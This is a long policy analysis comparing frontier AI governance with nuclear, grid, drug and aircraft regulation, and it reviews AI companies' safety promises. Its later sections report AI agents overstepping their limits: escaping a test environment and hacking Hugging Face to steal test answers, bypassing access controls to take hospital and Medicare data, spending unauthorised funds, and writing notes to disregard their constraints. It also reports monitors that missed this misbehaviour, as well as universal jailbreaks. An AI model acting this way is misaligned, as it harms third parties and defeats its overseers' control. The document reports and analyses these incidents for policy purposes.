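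Some critics think the NRC relied on INPO too much. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted government inspections of how managers ran their plants, and the NRC left much of this work to INPO in the mid-1980s. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from a 1987 complaint by an NRC official who thought the agency had given in to the industry. The NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. No such accident happened in the United States, which may be because INPO worked but could also be luck.

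Self-regulation worked less well for the electricity industry's coal ash, the toxic waste from coal plants. Utilities that opposed federal rules on the ash adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the government stepped back. In 2008 a dam at a Tennessee plant gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was also a member of INPO, so it took part in a strict system for its reactors, backed by a federal regulator, but had no such system or regulator for its coal ash.

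### Binding rules for the electricity grid

The electricity grid is perhaps the clearest test of whether a shared danger is enough to make companies act safely. Power lines connect neighbouring utilities, so a mistake by one can black out the others within minutes. After a blackout in 1965 left about 30 million people without power, the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards for running the grid, such as how operators should respond when a line fails, but they were voluntary.

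On 14 August 2003, power lines owned by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees the company had not trimmed enough. An alarm system had failed, and the operators did not understand the problem in time to stop it from spreading. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several NERC standards, and their first recommendation was to make the standards binding, with penalties.

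The voluntary standards were weak because NERC could not fine anyone, so F in the formula was little more than embarrassment. Better inspections would have raised p, but with F so small, p multiplied by F would have stayed close to zero. NERC understood this and had been asking Congress for binding rules since the late 1990s. Congress passed them only in 2005, two years after the blackout.

The 2005 law gave NERC a role similar to FINRA's, but for the grid. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, a limit that has since risen with inflation. The first binding standards took effect in 2007, and in 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.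 A fine of that size matters much more to a utility deciding whether to cut the trees near its power lines than it would to an AI developer with $200 million at stake.

NERC also shows that a regulated industry can run a system much larger than frontier AI. *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, a law review article that treats NERC as an SRO, reports that the grid has 5,800 major power plants and over 450,000 miles of high-voltage lines.

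But even with binding powers, NERC was slow to require protection against cold weather. In February 2011, cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas, and the staff of FERC and NERC recommended that plants prepare better for winter. NERC published voluntary guidance. In February 2021, a worse storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and over 200 people died. A binding standard for cold weather took effect in 2023, 12 years after the staff's recommendation. Supporters of an SRO for AI often promise that it will be faster than a government agency, but this part of NERC's history offers little evidence for that.

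### Self-policing and inspections

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) provide better evidence on how inspections affect whether companies keep their promises. They studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if the government closely inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

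The findings partly support the "gorilla in the closet" idea, since companies police themselves better when they expect an inspector. But a company that promises to reform only because the government is about to punish it may mostly want the government to leave it alone. This is a reason for caution about the September accord between the White House and the AI companies. Its signers had watched the government restrict their competitors' models over the summer, and no government inspector will check whether they keep their promises.

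### Which conditions AI developers meet

The table compares the three industries with frontier AI. The column for chemicals covers pollution, where the evidence of failure is strongest.

| Condition | Chemicals before 2002 | Nuclear power | Electricity grid since 2007 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
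| Little competition for customers | No | Yes | In many places | No |
| Someone outside the company checks it | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cheating costs more than it gains | No | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
| A capable regulator can step in | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Having few companies seems to help self-regulation, but it is not essential, since well over a thousand companies must follow NERC's rules for the electric grid. Chemical companies suffered for each other's accidents and still did not cut their pollution. Outside checks and penalties seem to matter more. King and Lenox similarly suggest that an industry needs sanctions from "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

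AI developers clearly meet the first condition. Thomas expects an SRO to have about a dozen members, fewer than INPO had. In April he noted that every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. A dozen chief executives could meet in private, as those of INPO's members do, and a bad grade in front of the others would probably bother them. In such a small group, though, a single company that stays out can ruin the arrangement by taking customers from the others.

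Competition is a bigger problem. For most of INPO's early history, utilities had their own territories, so one utility's engineers could help another without losing their employer any business. If Google lent an engineer to inspect Model A, the engineer might learn how to build a better rival model. The oil spill commission had the same worry about oil companies, whose technology varied more than the nuclear industry's and included more trade secrets. An AI body could use permanent inspectors bound by strict secrecy rules, but it would lose some of the peer contact that made INPO work.

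AI developers also share only some of the harm from each other's failures. They have good reason to fear a disaster at another company, because it could lead Congress to restrict every frontier model, as Three Mile Island brought stricter rules for every reactor. A smaller accident might only send customers to competitors, who may benefit from it. When Anthropic had to shut off Fable in June, businesses could buy a model from OpenAI or Google instead.

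Shared insurance could give developers more of a common interest. They could own an insurer together and make it charge more for weak security or poor testing. This might work for limited losses, such as those from a model hacking another company's network, but it would not cover the worst cases. Thomas points out that even the private insurers of nuclear plants offer liability policies of only $500 million, and the government provides another layer of coverage above that.

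Inspectors of AI developers would also have less to measure. A nuclear plant's automatic shutdowns and radiation doses give some warning that its managers are careless. Chemical companies had to report their emissions, so researchers could discover that Responsible Care was failing. AI developers publish test results, but they often choose the tests and can change them with each model. Reports of safety incidents under the new state laws may eventually give outsiders more useful data to compare.

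Of these conditions, the regulator is the one governments can change most directly. US officials showed in their dealings with Anthropic in June that they are willing to restrict a model. But the NRC could inspect reactors and had written rules for deciding whether they should run, whereas Washington's powers over AI are harder to predict and CAISI has lost influence. An unpredictable threat may frighten companies into cooperating for a while, but it gives them little idea how strict their own rules must be to avoid government intervention.

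## How far AI companies have kept their own safety promises

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, mostly with no inspector to check whether they kept them. Their record of keeping those promises is some guide to how they would behave in an industry body they partly ran. That record is hard to measure because outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

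In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
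- study AI's risks to society
- use AI to work on major social problems

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

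| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which might mean that belonging to an industry association helps companies keep their promises. But the members are also among the richest companies on the list, and most were already doing safety work when they signed. The scores can't show what any company would have done without the promises.

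The scores also varied a lot by promise. Every company published something about what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Labelling AI-made audio and images scored 92%, but companies that made neither passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Rewards for reporting flaws scored 34%, and half the companies got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

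Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme to catch insiders who might steal the weights.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, so the company may have acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and companies have good reason to keep some of their defences against theft secret. Some of the companies with a zero hardly develop models of their own. The method could also be too generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also undermined it. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises.

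Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as keeping them and require companies to publish the evidence, but the White House accord of September 2026 does neither.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits set in advance.

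Twelve companies published frameworks after the summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded these documents on 65 weighted criteria, based partly on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural for such a young field. They graded the companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

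*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grading a company directly against its framework leaves much open to interpretation. Before grading, an auditor could turn each commitment into specific controls, such as rules on who must approve a release and what record they must keep. Nobody has a reliable score for compliance with the most important Seoul promise, which is to stop if the risk is too high.

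It is easier to check whether a company published a framework at all. Mistral of France and Z.ai of China both signed in Seoul, but neither had published a full framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

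These grades measure companies' safety practices, not whether they kept their promises. A company could get an F without breaking a promise, either because it made none or because the promises it kept were inadequate. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

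### Complaints about broken frameworks

The best-documented breach of a framework is one that the company reported itself, and it is also one of the least serious. In October 2024 Anthropic said that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, says that these lapses posed minimal risk and that the extra days improved the tests. After missing the deadline, the company extended the testing interval to six months. The change may have been sensible, but a company with an outside regulator could not have made it alone.

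The complaints against OpenAI are more serious, and the company disputes them. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. Its framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, and that breaking its framework violated California's SB 53.

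OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called its framework's wording ambiguous and had no definitive test for whether a model could work this independently. OpenAI was also cautious in one respect, since according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report, it had no firm evidence that the model reached the High level but could not rule it out.

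That defence became harder to use in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Several safety experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the top risk level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the founder of the Midas Project agreed but acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute. The definition refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had reached the threshold.

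In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework allows development to continue once the company has specified the safeguards, so this does not prove that it broke its promise to halt development.

The Midas Project's September complaint is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. Under this framework, OpenAI would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on its next three major releases. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't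 assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, though it didn't tell the reporters so.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies, and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's opening page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so a company may be sued over a promise that misleads the public even if no AI law required the promise.

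### Promises that changed under competition

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. From 2023, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if it could not build them in time. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such pledge.

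Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

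Competition drove much of this. Anthropic argued that if it paused and others did not, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's earlier pledge had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

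The new policy keeps the protections Anthropic had already built, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also adds a public list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on overall risk that covers some models used only inside the company. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals. These changes make the company more open, but it still sets the goals and mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

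If Model A's developer had the same policy, it would still have to run its biology filters. But if a later model needed protection against theft by a foreign government, the developer could now go ahead without that protection and explain the risk in a report. Under the old policy, it would have had to wait until the protection was in place, unless it could use the escape clause.

Anthropic had also changed smaller rules when they were about to apply. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it revised a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Its policy also set a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and on 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher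 one. In the meantime Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it did not ignore the danger.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine some new models, when they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and grade, but less so for finding dangers that nobody has written a test for.

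The same month, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

### Incidents and late disclosure

A promise to monitor models does little good if the company doesn't notice when they misbehave. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. It added four cases that week, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September.

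In one of the four cases, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another AI system grading its work did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. In another case, on 26 June, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

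Outsiders sometimes discovered the problem first. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned about the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Eleven days later, it introduced a formal process for publishing such cases and released six new reports. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called this a step in the right direction but noted that the process remained internal and voluntary.

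The delay caused the most political trouble in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI said the agent had reached only aggregate statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had seen personal details (Mitchell, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, 2026). The government learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show there were delays in Canberra too.

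Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and to introduce "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that new laws may require AI companies to report security breaches. A reporting deadline would help with incidents that a company knows about. But if the deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident, as it is in California, a developer that doesn't notice a June breach until September can still report it on time. The law would therefore also need to require adequate monitoring.

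OpenAI's 19 published cases do not show that its models behave worse than its rivals'. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had hacked three organizations during testing, and a company that published nothing would appear to have a perfect record. The number also depends on what a company treats as an incident. The gap between OpenAI's 19 cases and the 80 or more losses of control in the California complaint may be due to different definitions, or to many cases that the public has not seen.

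### Restricted releases, pauses and unflattering findings

The companies have also limited access to their models when no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because of the model's hacking ability, and gave access to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could write working attacks on previously unknown flaws without human guidance, for under $50 in some runs. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

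Within a few weeks, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and then voluntarily gave up general sales of its best model. Its scaling policy does not seem to have required it to limit sales. As Williams and Freund noted, version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations less than two months earlier.

OpenAI twice paused some of its model development. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. By mid-October it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, according to Forlini. The company was under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face attack, so conscience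 was not its only motive. But it did make these short pauses without waiting for its rivals to agree.

OpenAI has also published findings that make its models look bad. One of its six September reports describes an unreleased research model that wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. Chan reported that in another case an agent uploaded files to the internet to get a citation, without asking the user. These reports are hard to see as marketing, since they cast doubt on both the models and the company's ability to control them. The blogger thezvi, often a critic of the company, praised it on another occasion, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards and describing the problem in detail.

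### Cost, visibility and rivals

The expense and difficulty of keeping each promise explain much of this record. Anthropic kept the biology filters, which it said it could run at reasonable cost, and dropped its commitment to security that it might not be able to achieve alone. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks each. The missing risk tiers are an exception, because writing down a tier takes almost no effort, though a high tier would commit the company to further safeguards.

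It is harder to judge whether companies are more likely to keep promises that the public can see. In the White House study, companies scored higher on visible promises, such as publishing a model's abilities, than on hidden ones, such as protecting its weights. But the researchers counted only public evidence, so hidden work would have scored badly even if every company had done it well. Anthropic also dropped its pause pledge, which was among the most visible promises in the industry. Visibility may have more effect on how a company abandons a promise than on whether it does. Anthropic had to announce and defend its change, whereas most of OpenAI's monitoring failures stayed unknown outside the company for months.

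Competition most affects whether companies keep promises to wait. Anthropic's old escape clause and OpenAI's 2025 revision both allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. But blaming competitors is also a convenient excuse, and the most burdensome promises tend to be the ones that give rivals an advantage. A few cases can't show whether companies break these promises because of competition or because keeping them is burdensome. On this record, Model A's developer would probably keep filters it had already built, and might stop for two weeks after a public accident. It would be much less likely to keep a promise to spend three months on tests while a rival prepared to launch.

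## What approval rules have done for drugs and aircraft, and whether AI tests can match them

A licence would make Model A's developer finish its tests whatever its rivals did. The delay helps only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Supporters of AI licensing usually point to two agencies that have made such decisions for decades, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines and the FAA for aircraft.

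### How the United States came to license drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it first. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This gave the agency something closer to a power to block drugs than a power to license them, because a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to as many as 180.

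Congress turned the FDA's review of new drugs into a licence in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on expensive new drugs that hardly worked, but his reforms might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, though some doctors had received it for trials. The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval, required companies to prove that a drug works, and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

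A company now tests a drug on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. In phase 1, researchers look for side effects and a safe dose, usually in fewer than 100 people. In phase 2, they try the drug on up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The stages take years, but they expose only a few people to a new drug while its dangers are least understood.

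An agency that approves products can make the mistake of approving a harmful one, or of delaying or refusing a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and their families testify before Congress. A patient who dies while a good drug is awaiting approval may never have heard of it, so an agency that wants to avoid blame has a reason to be slow. Demanding more proof prevents some harmful approvals but causes more delay, and only better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake.

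### What the 1962 law cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the harm from delay. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole difference to the law.

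The law was meant to reduce the number of drugs by removing useless ones. If it had mainly done that, approved drugs should have been better on average, but Peltzman found little sign that they were. He weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

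The claim that the law caused the whole decline is the weak point. Peltzman's model used only 15 years of data and did not account for how hard it was to discover drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Chemists might have already found the easy drugs, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better science might have made safety tests more expensive even without the law.

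Grabowski and colleagues used Britain for comparison because its drug industry was similar but its rules were looser until 1971. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States, so a large part of the American decline was probably unrelated to the 1962 law. They still estimated that regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug over the following decade, and they chose assumptions that would tend to understate its effect.

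Peltzman's article also left out safety. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), know of no published study showing that drugs are safer today than in the thalidomide era. This is a fair challenge to anyone who credits the 1962 law with preventing disasters. But the law did let the FDA stop a dangerous trial, and a shortage of studies doesn't mean the law had no effect.

People who can't get an approved product may also turn to something worse. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that a full account of the harm from FDA regulation has to include the unsafe or useless remedies people use while they wait, and he considers this harm important in the case of Covid vaccines. An AI licence could similarly lead a business that needs a model this month to download Model B, or a foreign model that no American agency has examined, instead of waiting for Model A to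 be approved.

### Faster reviews and industry fees

By the 1980s patients' groups and drug companies complained that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews in return for meeting deadlines, which are now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, puts the fee at $100,000 per application in 1993 and about $2.4 million in 2016.

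*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months in the period from 1980 until the fees began to 9.9 months after another reform in 2012. Fees do not always speed up approval. After Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs in 2012, the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 over the next three years, according to Mulligan.

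Whether faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through is disputed. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs had more safety problems later. In an earlier version of the research, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had four to five times the rate of withdrawals and serious warnings, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems. This counts against the explanation that harder cases take longer, because those drugs should also have been hard cases. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that hurried reviewers spend too little time on the last step, deciding on each drug's warnings and restrictions.

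The FDA rejected the earlier findings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalyzed the 2012 data after correcting what they considered clear errors and controlling for other differences between the drugs. They found that the link between deadlines and safety was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral.

The gains from faster approval may have outweighed any harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimated loss depends on how much harm each withdrawn drug did, and researchers disagree about the largest case, the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks.

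Researchers can do this kind of accounting for drugs because drugs mostly help or harm the people who take them, in numbers that can be counted. The gains from releasing Model A early would be spread over millions of users, and the possible harm might be a single epidemic that never happens, so nobody could add up the results after ten years and learn whether the reviews had been too fast.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

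The FAA approves a new aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show, through engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets detailed published rules. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual standard is a chance of at most about one in a billion per hour of flight. No test programme could fly for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the parts and assumptions about how pilots will respond.

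When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, it can ask for an amended certificate, and much of the old design does not have to meet the newest rules. This saves a lot of work and gives the manufacturer a reason to describe a new feature as a small change to an old one.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorizes some aircraft manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work. Flying became very safe under this arrangement. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

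### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The fullest account of what caused the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

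Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that crashed, that sensor failed, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before its crash, but landed safely because an extra pilot in the cockpit recognized what to switch off.

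Boeing's employees had found most of the danger years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed to this. In 2015, another of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

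In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the agency certified the aircraft a year later. Those officials learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. Four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to share the test result. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers, so ending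 delegation would not have solved the whole problem.

The FAA also did not use its power to withdraw approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in time to prevent the second crash. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

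Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had followed the regulations. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, replied that this was the problem, because the aircraft was "compliant and not safe, and people died" (Good Morning America).

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Under the new law, the FAA approves each employee who represents it, and those employees can speak directly to FAA engineers. Managers who pressure them can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls on its own. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind new or unusual features, such as how fast pilots will react, before it delegates the remaining checks.

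Delegation worked best when the company's engineers checked familiar parts against settled rules. It failed on a new system, when the company could decide how new that system was. AI developers would often be able to make the same decision. Google's plan, for example, would require a developer to attest to its safeguards before releasing a "substantially new" model. The developer of an updated Model A would have good commercial reasons to call the update minor.

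### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison with AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results. They think that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI badly, for four main reasons.

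The first problem is that an AI product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula, but an AI product could be the bare model, the model with its filters, or the model connected to a laboratory's equipment. Regulators also know roughly how a drug might hurt someone and can estimate the odds, but nobody can yet do this for the worst harms from AI. Those harms can reach people who never used the model, whereas a drug's risks fall mostly on the patient who takes it. Many parties may also handle a model, so the company that trained it may not be the one that makes it dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell still hoped that regulators would learn enough from lighter rules and better tests to make licences workable.

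Testing has improved since then, but so have the models.

### Tests without a pass mark

Aircraft designers have a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No government has set a comparable figure for AI, and recent tests of safeguards suggest that choosing one would be difficult. The British government's AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But they found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested, so none would have passed a rule that a model must have no universal jailbreak. Regulators could easily apply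 a rule that experts must need at least ten hours to find one, but nobody knows whether that would stop a terrorist group that could spend a year searching.

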